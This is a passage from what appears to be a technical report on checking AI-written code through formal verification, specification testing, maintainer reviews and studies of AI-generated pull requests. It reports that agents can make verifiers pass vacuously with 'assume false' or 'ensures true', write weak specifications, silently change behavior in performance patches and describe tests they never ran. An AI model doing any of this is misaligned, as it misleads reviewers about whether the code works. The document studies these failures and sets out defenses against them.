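| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus probably comes from how they handle integers. Dafny's have no size limit, while a Verus proof has to show that each result fits in a fixed-size integer. Bursuc and colleagues attribute most of Lean's low rate to the models' training, which included more mathematical proofs than proofs about code.

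Harder tasks appeared in 2026. VeriContest, a set of 946 competition problems in Rust, separately tests whether a model can write correct code and whether it can prove code correct. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems. But it completed only 13.95% of the proofs when given correct code and a correct specification, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its agent, which writes verified programs, succeeded on 28.0% of the hardest competition problems in its Dafny set.

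These figures are from models released before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they probably understate what current systems can do. Con-leche, a useful program with a complete proof, is better evidence. It runs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib. Lean shipped with it less than three months after Breitner began looking for a new way to build a trustworthy checker. However, Breitner is an expert, and a proof checker has an unusually exact specification.

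### What a verified program still assumes

A proof about source code doesn't cover processor faults, and it usually assumes that the compiler and outside libraries work correctly. For example, the database may not behave as the proof assumes. Translating verified code into another language can also fail. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) generated 9,731 verified Dafny programs for one benchmark, and 209 of them would not compile to Python.

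A proof also covers only the properties in the specification. The Django password check described earlier gave correct answers, but its timing revealed which usernames existed. It would still have satisfied a postcondition that covered only the answers.

In Dafny and Verus, an agent can write `assume false`, or the equivalent, and then prove anything. It can also replace a postcondition with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Bursuc and colleagues searched automatically for such assumptions and prevented the model from changing the specification. Any team that accepts verified code from an agent should do both.

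### Empty and mistaken specifications

When a model writes both the program and its specification, a high pass rate may mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On the HumanEval exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The system's example prompt contained test cases instead of postconditions, and Dafny assumes these test cases hold without proving them. For the programs without postconditions, the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the programs finish, and not that they gave the right answers.

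A postcondition can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition, `MaxCorrect`, accepts any result that isn't negative, so a program passes even if it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but 11.48% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.82% failed on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that don't match the problem, though some may have other causes, such as a faulty test. These were short problems with precise descriptions, so vaguer requests would probably produce more mismatches.

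A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a specification for this function, and the verifier reported no errors. But the specification required only that a lower-case letter become *some* upper-case letter, so "a" could become "Q". It also excluded inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly.

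Models also copy mistakes from code into specifications, just as they do with tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs along with the requirements. When a specification accepted the faulty program, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the code had misled the model in 17 cases and the specification was too weak in 12 in one set-up, and the counts were 21 and 13 in another. An agent should therefore write the specification from the request, before any code exists.

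### Testing a specification

A team can test a specification in much the same way as a program, using inputs and outputs that someone has confirmed:

1. Give it a valid input with the correct output. If the specification rejects the pair, it is too strict.
2. Change the output so that it is wrong. If the specification still accepts the pair, it is too weak.
3. Repeat this with unusual inputs, and confirm that the preconditions allow every input the program should handle.

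In the sorting example, if the input is 3, 1, 2, the first specification correctly accepts the output 1, 2, 3 but also accepts an empty list, which reveals the missing requirement. VeriContest includes both kinds of test for each of its main problems. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes how to automate the second step in Dafny. After a program passes, the system adds false claims about the program's results, one at a time. If the verifier can prove one of them, the system reports an error and prompts the model to try again.

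Running such tests is more reliable than asking a model whether a specification looks right. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), tests exposed errors in 191 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written. When the same model judged those specifications, it marked 49 of them (26%) as correct.

It also helps to ask a separate agent for the simplest wrong program that the verifier accepts. For the first sorting specification, the agent would probably find right away a program that always returns an empty list.

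### Whether ordinary software will be verified

Bursuc and colleagues argue for wide use of formal verification. It has remained rare because it takes much more human labor than programming, but AI could remove most of that labor. They imagine compilers that verify code as a final step and people who write only specifications. As evidence of rapid progress, they cite an older benchmark where models add the proof hints to existing Dafny programs. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025.

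The main objection is that most software has no agreed specification. Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to decide whether the shop's $100 threshold includes delivery. People also change their minds when they see the result, and each change may require a new specification as well as new code. Much of what matters in a web application, such as whether a page is easy to use, is hard to specify at all. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an ordinary blogging site written entirely in Lean. Leangineering proved only a few properties and checked the rest with the usual test suites, which send requests to the server and click through the pages in a browser.

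The objection is strong against verifying whole applications but much weaker against verifying parts of them. The shop could prove that no customer ever receives another customer's invoice, and it wouldn't have to specify anything else about the site. Someone would still have to define who owns an invoice, but the definition is short and the shop's owner can confirm it.

An existing program can also serve as the specification for a faster one. Con-ron's proof, for example, shows that the Rust code follows con-leche's algorithm. The same approach would suit many of the performance changes that agents make. For code that handles permissions, payments or complicated file formats, a short specification that an expert has read may soon take less work than the reviews it replaces. Tests and a person's judgment will probably still take less work for a page layout or a feature that changes every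 week.

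## Judging whether passing code is fit to keep

Code can be correct for every input and still be a bad addition to a project. Suppose an agent fixes the fifth draft of the discount function, which gave no discount on an order of exactly $100, like this:

```python
def price(total: float) -> float:
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    if total == 100:
        return 90
    return total
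```

This version passes all the earlier tests, and a verifier could prove that it meets the specification. But the discount is now in two places. If the owner raises it to 15% and a programmer changes `0.9` to `0.85`, an order of $100 will still cost $90 instead of $85. A maintainer would probably ask the agent to change `>` to `>=` instead.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The agents used GPT-5 and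 four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. Nobody told them whether a person or an agent had written a patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these.

That figure shows how much maintainers' decisions vary, so METR used it as a baseline and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model's adjusted score was 50%. This adjustment treats the maintainers as a check with a false reject rate of 32% and a false accept rate of zero. If they also accepted some patches they should have rejected, the agents' true scores would be lower.

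After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests (with a standard error of 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, though the adjusted averages put the share at a little over 40%.

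The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the variation may reflect differences between reviewers as much as between projects.

### Why they rejected them

The maintainer gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. So some of the rejected patches were wrong even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 had substantially more quality problems than the Claude models.

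The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. METR then counted every passing patch rated more than 80% ready as a success, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so the maintainers weren't objecting only to small details.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

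### How far the result carries over

Each agent in the study had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas people usually revise a pull request before a maintainer merges it. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That could have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse.

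Other features of the study helped the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed debugging files the agents had left behind. The maintainers also had no continuous integration, so they could not see linter results or run the project's tests, although they knew the patches had passed an automated grader.

The models are more than a year old, and the study doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed since. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, and it was reversed for scikit-learn.

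### An earlier comparison on larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared test results with manual review, on much larger changes. The human versions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects, including Hypothesis, the testing library described earlier, and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests.

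| Problem | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups had similar problems, so a pass was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the patch. But four patches are too few for reliable percentages, and both projects have unusually high standards. The reviewers estimated that each passing patch needed another 26 minutes of work, on tasks that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. An agent that runs the project's linter before it finishes could avoid some of that work.

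### How FrontierCode grades quality

METR's method needs new reviews for every new model. Maintainers instead write down their standards in advance for FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short request and the project's general guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the code.

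Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change does what the request asks | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's function names and structure |
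| Existing features, the build and the linter still pass | Commands that must finish with exit code zero |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within its scope | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a model checking where the edits are |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | A model compares the change with written instructions |

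Adapting the tests avoids rejecting correct code over function names, as happened in pylint, but the model could weaken a test while adapting it. The check on the agent's own tests applies only the minimum standard described earlier.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and wrote the others directly to the error stream:

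```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and tidied it up later, and METR's 68% baseline suggests such disagreements are common. A rubric applies one maintainer's standard consistently, but that isn't evidence that other maintainers share it.

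To test a rubric, its author tries to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author must also write four solutions of varying quality and confirm that their scores are spread out. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere they give the same 81% as the reduction in all grading errors, so it is unclear which they measured. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the claim.

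### Why FrontierCode scores are hard to compare

FrontierCode's scores depend heavily on the version and the set of tasks. The table shows the best scores in comparisons published by Cognition, except for the last row, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Published | Version and tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.0, the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
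| June 2026 | 1.0, the 100 hardest tasks (Main) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, all 150 tasks (Extended) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| October 2026 | 1.1, Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| October 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| November 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The first three rows show one model on one version, yet its score varies from 13.4% to 51.8%. Comparing only the first and last rows could therefore give the false impression that scores almost quadrupled in five months.

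Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains why the same model scores lower on the new version. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria now test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Extra blockers lower scores quickly because a patch has to pass them all. A patch with an independent 90% chance of passing each blocker would pass a set of seven 48% of the time and a set of ten 35% of the time.

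A patch that passes every blocker but misses some lesser criteria gets only partial credit, so the share of patches that pass every blocker is at least as high as the score, and probably higher. A score of 49.1% therefore also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of these models with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on version 2.0, but Kimi K3, the other company's model that Cognition built it from, fell just as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from being tuned to the older one. Cognition also published the drop itself. Still, the results have little outside confirmation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode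 1.1*, for example, takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard.

### How often merged code needs a fix

Another way to judge a change is to see what happens after the project merges it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared merged pull requests by five coding agents with merged pull requests by people. All came from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. The researchers identified fixes in three steps:

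1. They looked for a later pull request, labeled as a fix, that the project merged within 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files.
2. A model read both pull requests and decided whether the later one fixed something that the earlier one had introduced.
3. A person checked a sample of the model's decisions. The model was right about 90% of the fixes it had identified, so the researchers lowered the rates to allow for its mistakes.

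| Share of merged pull requests | Agents (2,012) | People (4,063) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Verified, allowing for the model's mistakes | 3.34% | 2.10% |

Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). Lighter review may partly explain the difference, since most agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. About half of the fixes arrived within a week. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, which saved people some effort, though someone may still have had to notice the problem and ask for the fix.

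These rates are far lower than the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers would have turned down, but the two results don't conflict. This study covers only changes that projects had already decided to merge. It also misses fixes that took longer than 30 days or changed different files. Poor code that works doesn't need a fix until someone tries to change it, which could take years for the discount function at the start of this section.

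Within a project, the number of commits (saved steps) in the original pull request was the best predictor of whether it would need a verified fix after the merge. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing one.

### Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

The most direct test of maintainability is to give people some code and measure how long they take to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran this test in *Echoes of AI* (2025) with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then each received one of the finished versions at random and extended it without AI.

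The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference on either measure. Assistants had also cut the first group's median time by 30.7%. This is good evidence that using AI doesn't necessarily produce code that others struggle with. But the experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before the arrival of agents that work alone, and it covered only one round of changes to one application. (The lead author works for CodeScene, whose quality score the study used, but the results for completion time don't depend on that score.)

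Studies that follow real projects for longer are less reassuring. They compare projects that adopted an AI tool with similar projects that did not, both before and after the adoption. Two common measures are the number of warnings from static checks and "cognitive complexity," a score that rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examines projects after their first pull request from an agent. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects that store more instructions and settings for AI tools alongside their code with projects that store fewer.

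| Projects | Increase in warnings | Increase in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | 30.3% | 41.6% |
| Adopted agents | About 18% | About 39% |
| Adopted agents, with few stored instructions | 24.1% | 52.7% |
| Adopted agents, with more stored instructions | 14.0% | 26.7% |

The projects that adopted Cursor worked significantly faster only in the first two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly, so the study doesn't support the common worry that AI tools fill projects with copied code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows agents' code after it is merged, cites the Cursor study as evidence that the warnings and complexity eventually slowed the projects down.

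Written instructions may help limit complexity, which rose less in the projects that had more of them. Those projects also added more new code, so the smaller rise isn't because their agents did less. But the instructions weren't assigned at random, and teams that write them may be more careful in other ways. The comparison of warnings is weaker than that of complexity, because the projects with few instructions were already following a different trend before they adopted agents.

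Borg and colleagues timed people at work in their experiment, while the long-run studies mostly counted features of the code that are supposed to make work harder. A 40% rise in complexity doesn't mean that changes take 40% longer. But the experiment's single round of changes can't show problems that build up over months. Finding out how much the extra complexity slows work would take a longer experiment, with current agents making many changes in a row. Until then, a team can track these code features in its own projects and check whether similar changes are taking longer.

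### Which qualities a program can measure

Automated checks can measure part of almost every quality maintainers care about, but usually not the part that determines whether the code is worth keeping.

| Quality | What a program can measure | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Whether the code follows the linter's rules | Whether the names are clear |
| Scope | Which files and how many lines changed | Whether an unrequested change was necessary |
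| Tests | Whether new tests fail on the old code | Whether they cover what matters |
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code | Whether two similar pieces should share code |
| Complexity | Branches, loops and nesting | Whether the problem requires them |
| Documentation | Whether each public function has a description | Whether the description is accurate and useful |
| Design | Whether one part uses another that is off limits | Whether the design will suit later changes |

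These measurements are better used to flag changes for review than to set targets for the agent. An agent that has to keep a function's complexity score below a limit may split the function into pieces that are harder to follow.

A model can help with the last column, as in FrontierCode, but someone has to explain what the project's maintainers want. Once a maintainer has done that, they can often turn the judgment into an automatic check. After rejecting the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, for example, the maintainer could add a linter rule against writing warnings directly to the error stream, which would stop agents from merging the same mistake.

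Judgments about the future are harder to turn into rules. The special case for a $100 order adds one branch and no repeated code, so none of these measurements would flag it. It is a poor choice because shops often change their discounts. If a law fixed the price of a $100 order at $90 regardless of the discount, the same line would be right.

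## Reviewing what has passed every automated check

After a change passes every check in continuous integration, a reviewer still has to decide whether the project needs it, whether it fixes the cause of the problem and whether it fits the rest of the design. Tests can't settle this because they don't show whether anybody needed the change.

A change can pass every test and still be one the project doesn't want. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives examples of unwanted changes. One rewrote code that the project was already phasing out. Another fixed a fault that a static check had reported but that could never occur.

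The shop's `DISTINCT` query hides the duplicates but doesn't fix the join that counts orders twice. A reviewer can find this kind of patch by asking why the duplicates appeared.

### Apache DataFusion's backlog

Apache DataFusion is an open-source engine that plans and runs database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, a December post, maintainer Andrew Lamb describes what happened when pull requests began arriving faster than people could review them. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

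Lamb believes most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. Opening a pull request used to take enough work to show that the author cared about the project, and maintainers felt they owed the author a careful reply. Now a reviewer may spend an hour on a request that took its author a minute.

The volume also overloaded the automated checks. Test jobs had rarely waited more than a minute or two to start, but on some days in the fall they waited more than seven hours. The project moved contributors' test runs to the contributors' own copies of the code, which use their GitHub allowance, and the wait on the main project fell back to minutes. (A contributor controls their own copy, so a project that does this should run the tests again itself before merging.)

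DataFusion also limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts, so they have to choose the ones that matter most. It asked agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Maintainers became quicker to close pull requests when the author ignored review comments or answered with unedited output from an agent.

Lamb now looks through approved changes before they merge and asks for revisions much more often. One change to the program's behavior arrived with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests. After several rounds of revision, the merged version had 191 lines and made clear what would change. In another case, Lamb asked the author to read the code's long comments and explain them in their own words, and the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

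The clearest example of a problem that tests could not settle involves subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Several authors each added a special case to make one new kind of query work, and each patch led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution. A reviewer who looked at only one of the patches could easily have approved it.

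This is one maintainer's account, and the changes all happened within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. The number of open pull requests is still rising. Lamb also notes that people have always sent changes that solve the wrong problem or treat only a symptom.

### What maintainers flag as low-quality AI work

Raskin and colleagues looked for the same problem across 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects. They searched for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "AI spam," then removed 173 false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects. Maintainers had flagged 62 pull requests opened in January 2026 and between 327 and 342 opened in each month from May to July.

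These pull requests were mostly small. The median one changed two files and 37 lines. Projects merged only 11 of them, and the median time to close an unmerged one was about six hours. Only 13.9% of pull request authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI.

The researchers then read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each request. A request could have more than one reason. The table lists the most common reasons, with build failures for comparison.

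| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Added no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| The author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another open request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| The build failed | 42 |

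(Raskin and colleagues write that most requests had no stated reason, but 439 is only about a quarter of them.)

Continuous integration would report few of these reasons. However, a maintainer who had already decided to close a request may not have mentioned a failed build. "Looked AI-generated" is also a weak reason, because it describes where the code may have come from and not what is wrong with it.

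The study can't show how common low-quality requests are. Many projects close them without using any of these terms, so the count is a minimum. Some of the growth may also come from maintainers adopting the word "slop." Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for 42% of the requests.

### Why projects merge or decline agents' work

Most pull requests by agents never receive such a label. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 of them by hand, all from 2025 and all with at least one human comment. Of the 353 that projects had rejected, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as somebody having already made the same change. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

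Among the 364 merged requests, 79.1% showed no visible revision after review. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer changed the code directly. The rest were unclear. The 79.1% is evidence that maintainers often found agents' work acceptable as it was, but the author may have revised the code privately before opening the request, and some reviewers may have approved it after a glance. The agents also differed. Projects merged 165 of 167 Codex requests without visible revision, but only 11 of 49 from GitHub Copilot.

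Reviewers often reject pull requests without explanation, whoever wrote the code. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, examined 654 rejected requests, with equal numbers from five agents and from people. Reviewers gave no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the people's. In the larger dataset they came from, projects had accepted 85.8% of finished requests by Codex, 82.6% by people and 55.0% by Copilot. A single acceptance rate for "AI code" would therefore hide large differences between agents.

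Other studies of rejected requests differ on the importance of faulty code. *VeeReview* (2026) cites an analysis of 306 unmerged fixes by agents, in which inactivity accounted for 17.3% and failed continuous integration for 6.9%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another analysis, in which functional failures were the most common problem among rejected requests that reviewers had commented on. Both findings could be true, since reviewers may be more likely to comment when they find a specific fault. A team that wants to learn from its rejections should record a reason for each one, even if it is only "duplicate" or "not wanted."

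### What makes a change worth reviewing

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience of code review. It asked how likely they were to accept different changes without further explanation, assuming that continuous integration had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely."

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
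|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behavior | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The kind of change mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Hardly anyone would accept security code from either without an explanation. Reviewers treated people and AI most differently for restructuring, where the author claims that behavior stays the same and existing tests may not be thorough enough to confirm it. They have some reason to be suspicious of AI changes, since nearly half of the agents' merged performance changes in the reruns described earlier altered behavior in ways the pull request didn't mention.

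The answers may overstate the gaps, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned an additional human explanation. They also show what reviewers think they do, which may differ from what they actually do when the queue is long.

The most common reason respondents put off reviewing an AI-written request was a vague, generic description (64.9%). About half put off reviewing when a very large change wasn't divided into parts, or when a change in behavior came without tests. Before starting, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues call the work left by a missing explanation, test or owner "reviewability debt," because the reviewer has to do it instead of the author.

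Some respondents proposed asking for evidence suited to the change, such as a trial run and a rollback plan for a change to a database's structure, or a screenshot for a change to a web page. This is more useful than just asking for "more tests," since an agent can write dozens of tests that pass with or without its change.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

The reviewer is often another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, using data from 2025. Of the agents' pull requests that were reviewed, 57.63% had only agents as reviewers.

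That figure is less alarming next to the 52.93% for people's requests. The next table shows the results recalculated as shares of all requests, including those that nobody reviewed.

| Reviewers | Agents' requests (9,616) | People's requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

At least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The main difference is that people rarely reviewed agents' work without other agents reviewing it too.

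About a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix" or "rebase," compared with under 2% on people's requests. The remaining comments include short approvals such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded human review doesn't show that anyone read the code. Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes apparently just because a coding agent had approved them. A project that relies on human approval should ask reviewers to write a sentence about what they checked.

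### How long reviews take

Good measurements of reviewing time are scarce. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A round could take a minute or an hour, so the number of rounds doesn't show how much extra time they spent. The six-hour median from Raskin and colleagues measures how long a request stayed open, and most of that time was probably spent waiting.

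The other figures are people's own estimates. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers in a study sponsored by Red Hat. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter) reports that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. But in the same survey, people who use AI believed it cut their review time by more than 40%, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

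These answers don't necessarily conflict. An AI summary may help someone read each change faster even as the queue grows and each change goes through more rounds of review. But people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and "large projects" are only part of a small sample.

None of these studies measured review times inside a company, where authors and reviewers usually know each other and can talk, so a company shouldn't use an open-source figure for *r*, the cost of a review in the earlier rule for accepting work unread. It can time its own reviewers for a few weeks on changes of similar size and risk made by agents and by people. The total should include later rounds and any repairs the reviewer makes, because the first reading may be the shortest part.

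### Maintainers who see contributions improving

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, a November 2026 post, de Icaza writes that early AI fixes usually treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year they have become roughly right. Users who would once have complained now send detailed patches.

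De Icaza values these requests even when the code needs work, because each one shows that a user ran into a real problem. Before reading a patch, de Icaza runs two AI reviewers on it. They often find design flaws and unintended side effects that would take hours to find by hand. If the author stops responding, de Icaza can repair the patch and merge it.

SwiftTerm differs less from DataFusion than it seems to. Lamb also wants changes from people who use the software, and de Icaza also complains about contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. SwiftTerm's pull requests seem to come mostly from its users, while many of DataFusion's come from accounts that send patches to dozens of projects. Project size probably matters too. Maintainers surveyed in the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*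 estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors.

Zorz gives another example of improvement. In 2025, the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, said that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, the worthless reports had stopped, and the project was receiving more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI. Better models may not be the only cause, because curl had announced in January that it was ending its rewards for security reports.

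De Icaza objects to rules about how people write code. The game engine Godot rejected a small, tested bug fix because de Icaza had disclosed using AI. Such a rule punishes honest contributors, because others can avoid it by saying nothing. It can also keep good fixes out of the main project, since AI makes it easy for a team to maintain its own version. De Icaza would instead require a person who understands the change, has tested it and can discuss it. Large projects might reply that banning AI takes less time, but a ban depends on disclosure, and few authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample disclosed anything.

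### Comparing the remedies

*Limits on contributors.* In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub has also let organizations apply the setting to all their projects at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). A limit takes almost no work and stops one account from filling the queue, but it does little when the requests come from many accounts. In Click, 256 accounts opened the 291 flagged requests, so at most 35 came from someone who had already sent one, and a limit of three would have blocked very few.

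*Required evidence.* A project can ask for a test that fails on the old code, a screenshot or a description of how to reproduce the problem. Some projects already use bots to close pull requests that lack the required evidence, which helps reviewers and shows authors what to add before trying again. But an agent can easily write a convincing description of tests it never ran, so evidence that the project can rerun is worth much more than a statement. The requirements should be lighter for small changes, or people will stop sending documentation fixes.

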